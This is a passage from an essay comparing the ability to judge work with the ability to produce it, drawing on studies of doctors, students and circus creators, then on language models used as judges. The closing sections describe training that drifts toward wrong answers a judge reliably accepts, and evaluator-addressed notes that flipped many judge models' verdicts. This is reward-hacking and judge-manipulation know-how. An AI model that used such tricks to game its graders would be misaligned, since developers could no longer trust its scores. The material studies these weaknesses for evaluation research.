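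Even if AI did cause it, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor who is paying less attention might do as well as ever if she were told that the next patient had an adenoma. It would be more worrying if she looked as carefully as before and could no longer see the adenoma.

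A longer study found that doctors did not get worse at working without AI. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Those who had already been good at finding adenomas improved. The study took place at a single centre, and the team included developers of the AI system. Three years should nevertheless be long enough to notice a serious loss of skill, so the drop in Poland may have had other causes or may depend on how a clinic uses the AI.

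Neither study shows what happens to judgment when people stop doing the work, because the doctors kept doing colonoscopies. The Polish doctors did many more than before. If their judgment got worse anyway, practice at guiding the camera was not enough to maintain it.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas. The quiz did not require them to write code, so it came closer to testing whether they could judge code than whether they could produce it.

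On average, the programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own.

This doesn't show whether the AI users lacked practice at writing code or at judging it. A programmer who works alone practises both, because she writes a line, sees that it fails and has to find out why. How people used the assistant offers a clue, because some had it write the code and others had it check the code.

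| How they used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or correct their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |

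The people who left the checking to the assistant had the lowest average, lower than those who had it write everything. The two people who let it write the code but then made sure they understood it had the highest. Their result suggests that learning to judge code doesn't mainly require practice at writing it. Trying to understand the code seems to have mattered more than writing it.

However, these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who is already confused is more likely to keep asking what is wrong with her code, and would probably have done badly on the quiz anyway. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to write the code or check it.

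## Judging one's own work

Most people constantly have to judge their own work because nobody else is there to do it. Ryle thought that people's appraisals of their own performances do not differ in kind from their appraisals of other people's. If he was right, a cook who can find the fault in a colleague's hollandaise can find the same fault in her own by the same means.

### An examiner who takes the examination

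Ryle rejected the idea of the mind as a private inner stage, and thought that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others. Suppose a student says she has understood an argument. Her teacher can test this by asking her to paraphrase it, invent an example or answer an objection, and she can test herself in the same way. She may have felt a click of comprehension, but if she cannot paraphrase the argument, she will admit that she had not understood it.

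Ryle allowed that judging oneself and judging others differ in degree. A pupil who wonders whether he is lazy has more evidence than his teacher, because he hears his own unspoken thoughts and is present whenever he makes an excuse. But because he is examining himself, he finds it hard to be neutral and cannot watch his own face. Ryle also admitted that he would probably be more easily satisfied with his own understanding of an argument than with somebody else's.

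This last concession could matter a great deal. A cook who is more easily satisfied with her own sauces will accept more of the bad ones, so her false-alarm rate will be higher for her own sauces than for other people's, even if she looks for the same qualities in both. Ryle's remark allows this difference to be any size, but the remark would be wrong if people who judged others' work well gave verdicts on their own that were unrelated to its quality.

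### Hearing a wrong note before playing the right one

People who teach themselves seem to need judgment that is ahead of their performance. A beginner on the violin plays a note flat, hears that it is flat and moves her finger. For months her finger keeps landing in the wrong place, and she keeps hearing the mistake. The argument from learning generalises from cases like hers:

1. A learner who corrects a fault without help has to notice it.
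2. If she cannot yet avoid the fault, she notices it before she can perform without it.
3. So for a time she can tell that a performance is faulty although she cannot give a better one.

The second step excludes slips. A practised typist who sees that she has typed "teh" could have typed the word correctly, so noticing the mistake does not mean she can judge typing better than she can type.

Learners can recognise work better than their own best, but that does not make them good judges in general. A violinist, for example, may hear every flat note and miss clumsy phrasing. To improve, she only needs to hear slightly better than she plays. But once she plays in tune, she will stop improving unless she starts to hear other faults.

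### How students come to share a teacher's standard

Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, makes a similar argument about schools. He is puzzled that students often improve little even when their teachers regularly judge their work accurately. He thinks that to improve, students must know what standard they are aiming for, compare their work with it as they produce it, and do something that narrows the gap. A grade alone helps little with this, because a student who gets a C learns that her essay was mediocre, but not what a better one would be like.

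Teachers find the standard hard to pass on because they can usually recognise good work more easily than they can describe it. Sadler collected at least fifty published criteria for judging written work, from spelling to "flair". Telling a student that her essay lacks coherence doesn't help if she can't see which of her paragraphs hang together. If understanding an activity is the ability to assess it, as Löwenstein argues, the student does not yet understand what her teacher wants.

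Sadler recommends giving students a written description of each level of quality and several examples of it, so that they see how two essays can be equally good in different ways. They should also practise judging work alongside someone who already judges it well. Students in a pottery workshop get some of this practice without anyone planning it, because they see one another's pots and hear what the teacher thinks of them, while students who write essays at home may never read a classmate's.

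On this account, judgment is necessary for improvement but not sufficient. Sadler quotes the eighteenth-century writer Shenstone: "Every good poet includes a critick; the reverse will not hold." A student may recognise the theme of a novel once somebody has named it, yet be unable to find the theme of one she has not studied.

Sadler does not test his theory with an experiment, and his opening observation has other possible explanations. Some students may lose interest in an essay once they know the grade. Others may see exactly what is wrong but not know what to do instead, and so fail to meet his third condition. So a student who fails to improve does not necessarily lack judgment.

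### Leaving the verdict to a teacher or a hoop

One might object that learners don't need good judgment of their own if they can find out in some other way whether they succeeded. A boy practising basketball can see whether the ball goes in. If he repeats whatever he did before his successful throws, he may improve without judging his technique. In his case, the argument from learning shows only that a beginner can recognise a miss, which anyone can do.

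Sadler accepts that his theory matters less for tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong. He is concerned with work that people judge by several criteria at once, most of them matters of degree. Someone practising basketball shots can see the ball bounce off the rim, and the next throw will be much like the last. A writer gets no such obvious sign that a paragraph is incoherent. A teacher can point out the problem, but usually only after the essay is finished, and the comment is about that essay. The next essay will consist of different sentences, so to use the comment the writer has to recognise the same fault in a new form.

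A patient teacher could sit beside a student and object to each bad sentence as the student wrote it. After a few thousand objections, the student might write well from habit and still be unable to tell a good paragraph from a bad one. The argument from learning doesn't rule this out, so it applies only to people who have to correct themselves, and it supports a substantial gap between judging and performing only where mistakes are hard to see. That still includes a lot of learning, since even pupils with good teachers do much of their practice alone.

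### Faults that weak performers do not see

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that the skills people need to do something well are often the same skills they need to tell whether they, or anyone else, have done it well. People who lack these skills therefore perform badly without realising it. This seems to conflict with the argument from learning. If their claim were true of violin playing, the beginner could not hear that her notes were flat until she could play in tune.

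In one study, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with a part underlined, and the students decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. They then estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how they ranked among the other students. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked on average at the 10th percentile, which means above about 10% of the students, but put themselves at the 61st. The highest-scoring quarter ranked at the 89th percentile and put themselves at the 70th.

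Four to six weeks later, the students in these two groups each marked five other students' tests. The high scorers' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the low scorers' at 0.37. The high scorers were wrong by about 1.8 questions per test and the low scorers by about 3.5. After seeing the other tests, the high scorers raised their estimates of their own rank, because they had overestimated how well their classmates had done. The low scorers did not lower their estimates.

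The low scorers misjudged other people's answers as well as their own, which is what Ryle would expect. A student who misunderstands a grammar rule will approve the same mistake whoever makes it.

But the study doesn't show that judging grammar requires the ability to write grammatically, because nobody had to write anything. The test asked students to pick out correct wording, which is itself a kind of judging. To mark a classmate's test, they had to work out the right answers, so in effect they took the test again. Unsurprisingly, those who had done badly the first time also did badly the second. Kruger and Dunning's study of humour has the same limitation, since the students rated jokes but did not make any.

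### How much regression to the mean explains

One objection is that regression to the mean could explain the students' errors in estimating their own rank. People who get the lowest scores on a test have usually had some bad luck, and their estimates tend to be too high because they don't fully reflect it. The highest scorers have usually had some good luck, so their estimates tend to be too low. The same effect makes weak cooks tend to rank higher as tasters. Kruger and Dunning acknowledge the effect but reply that regression alone would produce errors of similar size at the top and the bottom, whereas the low scorers' errors were much larger.

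That reply would work if students had ranked themselves correctly on average, but their average estimate was the 68th percentile, and the true average has to be about the 50th. Suppose every student had given that average estimate, whatever their score. Then none of them, from the best to the worst, would have had any insight into how well they had done. The last column of the table shows the errors they would have made.

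| Group and measure | True figure | Students' estimate | Error | Error if everyone had given the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter, percentile rank | 10 | 61 | +51 | +58 |
| Highest quarter, percentile rank | 89 | 70 | −19 | −21 |
| Lowest quarter, correct answers out of 20 | 9.2 | 12.9 | +3.7 | +6.0 |
| Highest quarter, correct answers out of 20 | 16.4 | 16.9 | +0.5 | −1.2 |

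The students' actual errors in estimating their rank are close to those they would have made if none of them had any insight, so they are poor evidence that weak students have less insight than strong ones. According to an article in Scientific American, asking people to compare themselves with others also greatly exaggerates the lowest group's error. When the students estimated how many questions they had answered correctly, the low scorers were too optimistic but still guessed lower scores than the high scorers did.

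Even these estimates are not evidence that low scorers had less insight into their own performance. The average student answered 13.3 questions correctly and guessed 15.2. Low scorers were 4.1 questions below the average score, and their guesses were 2.3 below the average guess. High scorers were 3.1 above the average score, and their guesses were 1.7 above. In both groups, the difference in guesses was about 55% of the difference in scores. Low scorers might still have guessed more erratically than high scorers, but group averages cannot show that.

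The objection does not account for the difference in how well the two groups marked other people's tests. If luck had helped to separate the groups on the first test, the gap between them should have narrowed when they came back, but the low scorers still marked much less accurately.

Kruger and Dunning's experiment on training survives it too. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles. In a typical one, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because only an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. The lowest-scoring quarter solved 0.3 of the ten puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5.

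A random half of the students then had a ten-minute lesson in solving such puzzles, while the rest did an unrelated task. Afterwards everyone marked their own answers right or wrong. Among the lowest scorers, those who had the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for the others. Those who had the lesson lowered their average estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

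Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because the students had already finished the test and were randomly assigned to get the lesson or not. The lesson also did not simply make students pessimistic about their answers, since the best students who had it raised their estimates.

In these puzzles, a student who sees why an answer is wrong can usually correct it at once, so students are unlikely to judge answers much better than they produce them. The violinist, by contrast, knows what she should be playing, but her finger doesn't yet land in the right place. Kruger and Dunning make an exception for skills like hers. They mention basketball coaches who cannot dunk, and art appraisers who judge calligraphy but lack the steady hand to produce it.

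The argument from learning therefore applies best to faults of execution, while Kruger and Dunning's claim applies best to faults of understanding. Both kinds of fault can occur in most skills. A student may know that the ending of her essay is dull but not realise that her main argument assumes its conclusion. She can work on the ending by herself, but will probably need someone to tell her about the argument. Kruger and Dunning add that people seldom hear such criticism in everyday life, and that those who do can often blame the failure on something other than a lack of skill.

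### Other people's circus acts and one's own

The students in the grammar study judged both their own answers and other people's badly. People can also judge others' work fairly well and be wrong about their own. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, asked 339 circus professionals to forecast how successful new acts would be with audiences. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 of them were creators, who come up with acts, 120 were managers, and 42 did both jobs. Another 150 people from outside the circus took part.

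Each participant watched ten videos and predicted what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg compared these forecasts with the responses of 13,248 members of the public, who each watched one video. These viewers rated the video and could share it or give some of a small bonus they had earned to the performers.

Creators predicted the success of other people's novel circus acts more accurately than managers did, but they overestimated their own. Managers did no better than people from outside the circus, and people who did both jobs fell between creators and managers. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that creators with a strong record were especially bad at forecasting, probably because they were overconfident.

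Lee (2016) reports that most of the managers had once been creators, so having made acts in the past was not enough for them to judge acts as well as current creators did. Berg thinks the difference lies in the work they do now. Creators look for new possibilities, which helps them see how an unusual act might succeed, while managers mostly compare acts with what has worked before. Alternatively, the creators who became managers may have been worse forecasters from the start.

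Berg tested his explanation in a laboratory experiment. He randomly assigned some people to think up new products and others to describe criteria for evaluating them, then had everyone rank four other product ideas. Those who had thought up products were more likely to rank the best idea first. Random assignment rules out differences in career, but a short exercise does not make anyone a skilled inventor, so the result reflects frame of mind more than skill. The best idea was also highly novel, so people who had merely come to like novelty would have chosen it too. In an abstract of the paper, Berg calls the result causal evidence for his explanation. The summary in Baker Retailing Center's *Funded PhD Research* more cautiously states that the creators' advantage "may be tied to" this difference between the roles.

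Berg's participants were also predicting popularity rather than judging quality. Popularity and quality overlap in the circus, where acts are partly meant to please the audience, but Berg's results would be weaker evidence about people who judge surgery or joinery.

Creators might overestimate their own acts for reasons other than vanity. An acrobat remembers that a trick took her two years to learn, and may forget that the audience can't see this. Choosing which act to show can also produce the error. Suppose she has five acts that would all do equally well, and her estimates are too high for some and too low for others. If she enters the act she thinks is best, she will enter one she has overestimated. The creators in Berg's study presumably sent in acts they thought were good, whereas they watched a random selection of other people's.

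One could test how much ownership itself matters by having people judge their own work without recognising it. A translator could rate two hundred anonymous sentences, including some she had translated years earlier and forgotten. If she rated these as accurately as the rest, but too highly once she learned they were hers, knowing this would only have made her more lenient. Her ability to judge would be the same for her own work and other people's, as Ryle thought.

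Teachers cannot easily make students forget what they wrote last week. Sadler suggests that students start by judging classmates' work, because they are less defensive about it and it shows them a wide range of faults in answers to the same task. A student who has just noticed dull endings in four classmates' essays may be less likely to overlook one in her own.

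## How far machine judges outrun their own answers

Companies that build language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, need far more verdicts on their models' answers than the few hundred a teacher can collect by having students mark one another's essays. They often get these verdicts from other language models or from the model that wrote the answer. Judging and producing are easier to compare in a model than in a diver or a cook, because a model can attempt thousands of questions and also mark other models' answers to them.

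### How a language model grades an answer

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, define a machine judge as a model combined with a prompt that contains the criteria. The same model can write an answer under one prompt and grade it under another.

Some prompts have the model score an answer, for instance from 1 to 10, and others have it choose between two answers. One prompt of the second kind, in *TrustJudge* (2025), tells the model to consider accuracy, depth and creativity, among other things, explain its choice briefly, and finish with A, B or C, where C means a tie. Developers can also break the standard down into a checklist or rubric. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) asks the judge six general questions about each answer, such as whether it is complete, and a few specific to the task.

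The judge's task becomes much easier if the prompt includes a correct answer, known as a reference. A prompt in *SLMJury* (2026) gives the model a question, the correct answer and a student's answer. The model must ignore the student's reasoning and reply "Correct" or "Incorrect" depending on whether the final answers match. A judge with this prompt doesn't need to be able to answer the question, just as a clerk can mark a medical examination from a list of answers without knowing medicine.

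Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge or another program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes four ways of scoring. One program checks for an exact match with the correct answer, another checks whether mathematical expressions are equivalent, and a third runs code on test cases. For the remaining questions, a language model compares the answer with the correct one.

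All four methods require someone to supply the correct answer or the tests. Nobody can do this for an unsolved mathematical problem, so the judge has to rely on its own ability. To train a model to do work that no person or existing model can do, developers will need verdicts from judges who could not do that work themselves.

### Leike's principle and Wentworth's objection

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, who then led this research at OpenAI, hoped that AI systems would eventually do much of it. In December 2022 he listed five reasons to expect this to work in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. One was that "evaluation is easier than generation", which he called a very general principle that also holds for alignment research.

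The researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. He thinks people get the opposite intuition from problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords. These problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are by definition easy to check. For other problems, producing a solution can be easier than checking one. A beginner can write a program that stops after printing "hello", but no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop.

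One could reply that a judge doesn't have to assess every possible submission. If she asks for a program that stops and gets one she can't follow, she can reject it and ask for a simpler one. She will reject some good programs, so her hit rate will be low, but her false-alarm rate can be low too. This works only if some good solutions are simple enough for her to follow, which may not be true of the hardest research.

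Similar counterexamples came up in a talk, such as that signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's own signature. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, claimed only that judging is easier than producing in academic research, including alignment research. Experiments can test this narrower claim on particular kinds of work.

### Models that wrote better than they chose

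An early set of experiments suggested that language models might be better at producing work than at judging it. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues proposed that models can produce expert-looking work without understanding it, because they are trained to reproduce such work. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. In one version of each task, the model wrote an answer and paid workers decided whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model picked the correct answer from several candidates.

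In 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. How well the models chose depended heavily on the candidates, so this doesn't show that they judged worse than they wrote in any absolute sense. GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the wrong candidates were far off the topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People did about equally well with both kinds.

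West and colleagues also questioned models about what they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then said the story mentioned only one design. The researchers assumed that people would make almost no such mistakes about their own stories, but did not test this. Both models are long out of date, so the experiments show that a model can be better at producing work than at understanding it, but not that this is true of today's models.

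### What the generation-verification gap measures

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure that does not require a comparison with people. A model writes many answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the researchers see how much better the answers get if the better-scoring ones count for more. They call the improvement the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

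Here f is the model that writes the answers and g is the model that judges them, though f and g may be the same model. J(f) is the average quality of all the answers. Each answer gets a weight w(g) that depends on the judge's score, and J(f[w(g)]) is the weighted average quality. In the simplest case, accepted answers have a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then marks its own answers, accepting 30 of the 40 right ones and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 45 accepted answers, 30 are right, or 67%. The gap between this and the original 40% is 27 percentage points. If the model had accepted every answer, or accepted them at random, the gap would have been about zero.

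A positive gap means only that the verdicts contain some information about which answers are right, not that the model judges better than it answers, as the name suggests. The gap also depends on how good the answers were to begin with. If 95 of the 100 answers had been right, the same hit rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of 25% would have raised the share of right answers to 98%, a gap of only 3 points. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. It is 44% in the first case and 66% in the second, although the hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both.

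In their main experiments, Song and colleagues had each model answer every question 128 times. Very small models gained nothing from marking their own answers to school mathematics problems, even though they got some of them right. Among larger models, the relative gap was greater for those trained with more computation, at least with some ways of asking for the verdict. When one model judged another's answers, the gap increased with better judges and decreased with better writers, presumably because a good writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

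### Where checking is cheap

Sudoku should be ideal for a judge, since checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four puzzles. The largest version of the model Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of them, but 25.8% of the answers it selected were correct, so judging almost tripled its success rate. A version about a tenth of the size solved 2.1%, and judging did not improve that rate.

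The smaller model failed at a check that most children could do. Song and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains a lot of checked mathematics but very little checked Sudoku. If a problem is in NP, an efficient program exists for checking its solutions, but a given model may still be unable to check them.

Developers can avoid this difficulty by using an ordinary program as the judge. A Sudoku checker takes only a few lines of code and never misses a repeated digit. Code can also be checked automatically when there are good tests. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly check whether it works.

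Trying out a website reveals only some of its faults. A visitor can see that the photographs load, but not that anybody could read her private messages by changing a number in the address. Test cases also miss faults, because they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. A judge who has to find the remaining faults must read the code, so the check is no longer quick.

### Where the judge has to solve the problem again

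Checking may be no easier than answering when the question is about a fact. Someone who doesn't know which year a treaty was signed usually can't tell whether 1648 is right. Song and colleagues found that models gained less than one percentage point from marking their own answers to 3,610 factual questions, even though the largest version of Qwen-2 answered 41% of them correctly. A blog post, *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, similarly argues that asking again adds little if the judging prompt closely mirrors the one that produced the answer.

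Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether models can judge answers to questions they get wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, for example about how a lease affects a company's accounts, and the researchers added 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200. Human experts marked the 1,200 answers, and the researchers left out the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

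The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts when they had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Expert's reference, judge had answered correctly | Expert's reference, judge had answered wrongly |
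|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. An expert's reference removed most of the difference. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference before judging, its agreement rose to 0.86 on questions it could answer but fell to 0.16 on the others, because it was comparing the answers with its own mistake. Kruger and Dunning's weaker students also judged poorly when they marked other people's grammar tests.

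These results seem to support Ryle, but two other explanations could account for part of the difference. Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be harder, so their answers may be harder for anyone to judge. The judges had also written some of the answers they were judging. When GPT-4o got a question wrong, the incorrect answer in a pair was sometimes its own, so a bias towards its own answers would look like an inability to judge the question.

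References also have to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked the existing GPT-4-written references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Judges given deliberately wrong references rejected many correct answers, though they occasionally detected the error and overruled the reference.

Newer judges are much better but show a similar pattern. Subramanian tested several on 350 pairs of answers from the JudgeBench benchmark, where guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.6 chose the right answer 84.4% of the time when it had to reply immediately and 93.1% when it could reason first. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 65.6% to 84.0%.

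Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which give a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. They scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on their own. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a short reference answer for each question, 11 of them scored above 90%, about as well as the best judges that could reason. So a judge does well if either it or another model has worked out the answer, and one answer is enough to judge many. In another test, a single reference answer helped a decision model choose among 16 answers about as accurately as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, for about a sixteenth of the cost.

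Good references also make the choice of judge model matter less. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), three recent judges marked the same puzzle answers, and no model's score differed by more than 1.6 points between judges.

A judge may not need to be better than the model it judges, as long as it makes different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how much probability a second model assigned to one model's answer. In their example, the first model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second assigns that year a low probability. They also tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Given a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the second model assigned the wrong one a lower probability about 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty identified the wrong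 one only 59% of the time.

On these questions, the method did not work noticeably better when the second model was much more capable than the first, but a more capable second model did help on open-ended trivia. The method still depends on what the second model has learned, because a model that would also answer 1942 would not rate that answer as unlikely.

### Recognising a correction one could not make

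Krumdick and colleagues gave their judges either the whole answer or no help. A judge can also be shown a faulty piece of work beside a corrected one, and may then recognise the improvement, as a student may recognise a better ending to her essay once somebody suggests it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether models can recognise corrections that they could not make unaided.

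One experiment started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, into which another model inserted errors. In one example, a command for deleting inactive users' accounts lost the part that limited it to inactive users, so it would delete every account. A large model and a small one then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without feedback about what was wrong. The large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The small model fixed 42.7% and 77.9%.

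Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested judging on errors that the small model had fixed only with the help of feedback. For each error, the large model, which did not see the feedback, chose between a revision that fixed the error and one that didn't. It chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the error itself without feedback, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed feedback.

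The difference of 15.5 points shows that the errors a model fails to correct also tend to be the ones it fails to notice. The large model's preference for its own work can't explain this, because the small model wrote both revisions, but some errors may simply be harder both to correct and to notice. The 72.2% is well above chance, so the large model often recognised a correction it had not managed to make. It may have failed only through bad luck, since it had one attempt at each correction. One could check this by giving it twenty attempts and keeping only the errors it never fixed.

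Better-written work seems to be harder to judge. When the large model wrote both revisions, a stronger judge preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. When the test used real user complaints instead of artificial errors, and the large model again wrote both revisions, the same judge preferred the one that addressed the complaint only 34% of the time. This figure is less reliable because another model decided which revisions addressed the complaint, and human annotators often disagreed with it.

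### Training a judge of proofs

Missing steps in mathematical proofs are a particular problem for judges because they leave no false statement to notice. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested this by deleting a necessary step from worked solutions and asking judges whether the answer followed. The judges accepted between 78% and 99% of the incomplete solutions. They also accepted nearly all of the complete ones, but this was little evidence that they could tell the two apart.

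A judge has to reconstruct the derivation to notice that a step is missing, as a referee does when an author writes "it is easy to see that". These judges were small by 2026 standards, with at most 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A stronger judge might also accept an incomplete solution because it had filled in the missing step itself, which would be less worrying.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that training can greatly improve a model's judgment of proofs. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain, models that had learned mathematics from rewards for correct final answers often approved proofs with obvious flaws. The team therefore trained a judge, which they call a verifier, and used it to train a model that writes proofs, the prover. The procedure had five main steps:

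1. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed.
2. They trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Its reward was higher the closer its score was to the experts'.
3. They trained a second judge to check whether the faults on the verifier's list were real and justified the score.
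4. They trained the prover to write proofs that the verifier would score highly, and to assess each proof itself.
5. They used the prover's new proofs, which contained subtler mistakes, to train the verifier further.

The prover needed training in self-assessment because it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. This gave it some reward for identifying mistakes and much more for fixing them. A worthless proof rated as perfect scored 0, the same proof with a correct explanation of its errors scored 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment scored 1.

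For the hardest contest problems, the prover wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times and revised the best for up to sixteen rounds. Human experts then marked the results. The prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

When the prover did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. Like the beginner on the violin, it could tell that something was wrong before it could do better. This fits Leike's principle, but the prover had to learn to find its faults. By the end, the same model was both prover and judge, and the team started each round of the prover's training from the latest verifier. The two abilities therefore grew together, and the contest results do not show how well a model could judge these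 proofs if it could not write them.

### Where people do not agree on the standard

An essay or a story often has no correct answer to use as a reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to insert errors into creative writing. Human annotators confirmed that the changes had spoiled 92% of a sample of technical answers but only 59% of a sample of creative ones. Swapping two names, for example, ruins a set of instructions but may not harm a story. The researchers therefore left creative writing out of their main results.

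Researchers usually evaluate a machine judge by measuring how closely it agrees with people. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compares models' judgments with people's on 20 datasets. The models judged some things reliably, such as whether an answer followed instructions, but their agreement with people varied widely across tasks and depended on the people's expertise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a model's marks for a Polish legal qualifying examination differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

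A model that agrees poorly with people's ratings may still judge well. In Subramanian's experiments, even the judges that agreed best with people's ratings of helpfulness reached a correlation of only about 0.5, yet some of them chose the correct answer in more than four out of five JudgeBench pairs. If the raters disagreed with one another, as the surgeons did about videos of kidney-stone operations, no judge could have agreed closely with all of them. Even high agreement would be weak evidence of good judgment if the raters preferred longer or more confident answers.

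This makes it hard to say whether a model judges stories better than it writes them. One could ask a hundred experienced editors to rank the same stories, then test the model only on the pairs where nearly all of them agree. That test would be fair but rather easy, because the pairs that divide the editors probably take the finest judgment.

### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

A judge that makes few mistakes may still be a poor choice for training a model, because training makes whatever the judge accepts more common, including any bad answers it reliably accepts. This can happen without the model intending to deceive the judge, or even representing the judge at all.

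Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers. Of these, 300 are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Another 690 are wrong in ordinary ways, and the judge accepts 5% of them. The last ten are also wrong, but they include the claim that an expert has confirmed the result, and the judge accepts every answer with that claim. Overall, the judge is right 93% of the time. Now suppose each round of training makes the model reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions.

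| Rounds of training | Share of answers that are correct | Share of answers that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% |
| 20 | 78% | 92% |
| 33 | 48% | 95% |
| 50 | 13% | 99% |

At first the training works very well because it removes the ordinary mistakes. But the judge rejects one in ten correct answers and none of the wrong answers that contain the special sentence, so the ratio of these wrong answers to correct ones grows by about 11% every round. By the fiftieth round, almost all of the model's answers are wrong but the judge accepts almost all of them, so a developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would think the model had steadily improved.

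In real training, developers can stop early or check some of the answers by hand, and if the model never happens to write the special sentence, training can't reinforce it. Developers therefore benefit from knowing in advance which of the judge's mistakes a model is likely to find, which is the subject of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). Six of the judges it covers scored between 93% and 99% on 1,000 of a model's own answers, half of them correct. Such scores can hide a serious weakness. If five of the 500 wrong answers contained a trick that always worked, accepting all five would lower the judge's score by only half a percentage point.

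Subramanian tested for one such weakness by adding a note addressed to the evaluator to each pair's wrong answer. The note reversed fewer than 5% of previously correct verdicts for five of the 14 decision models, and between 17% and 49% for the other nine. The most vulnerable, Mercury-Decide, had the fifth-best JudgeBench score of the 14 without the notes, so a model can score well on ordinary answers and still be fooled by deliberately misleading ones.

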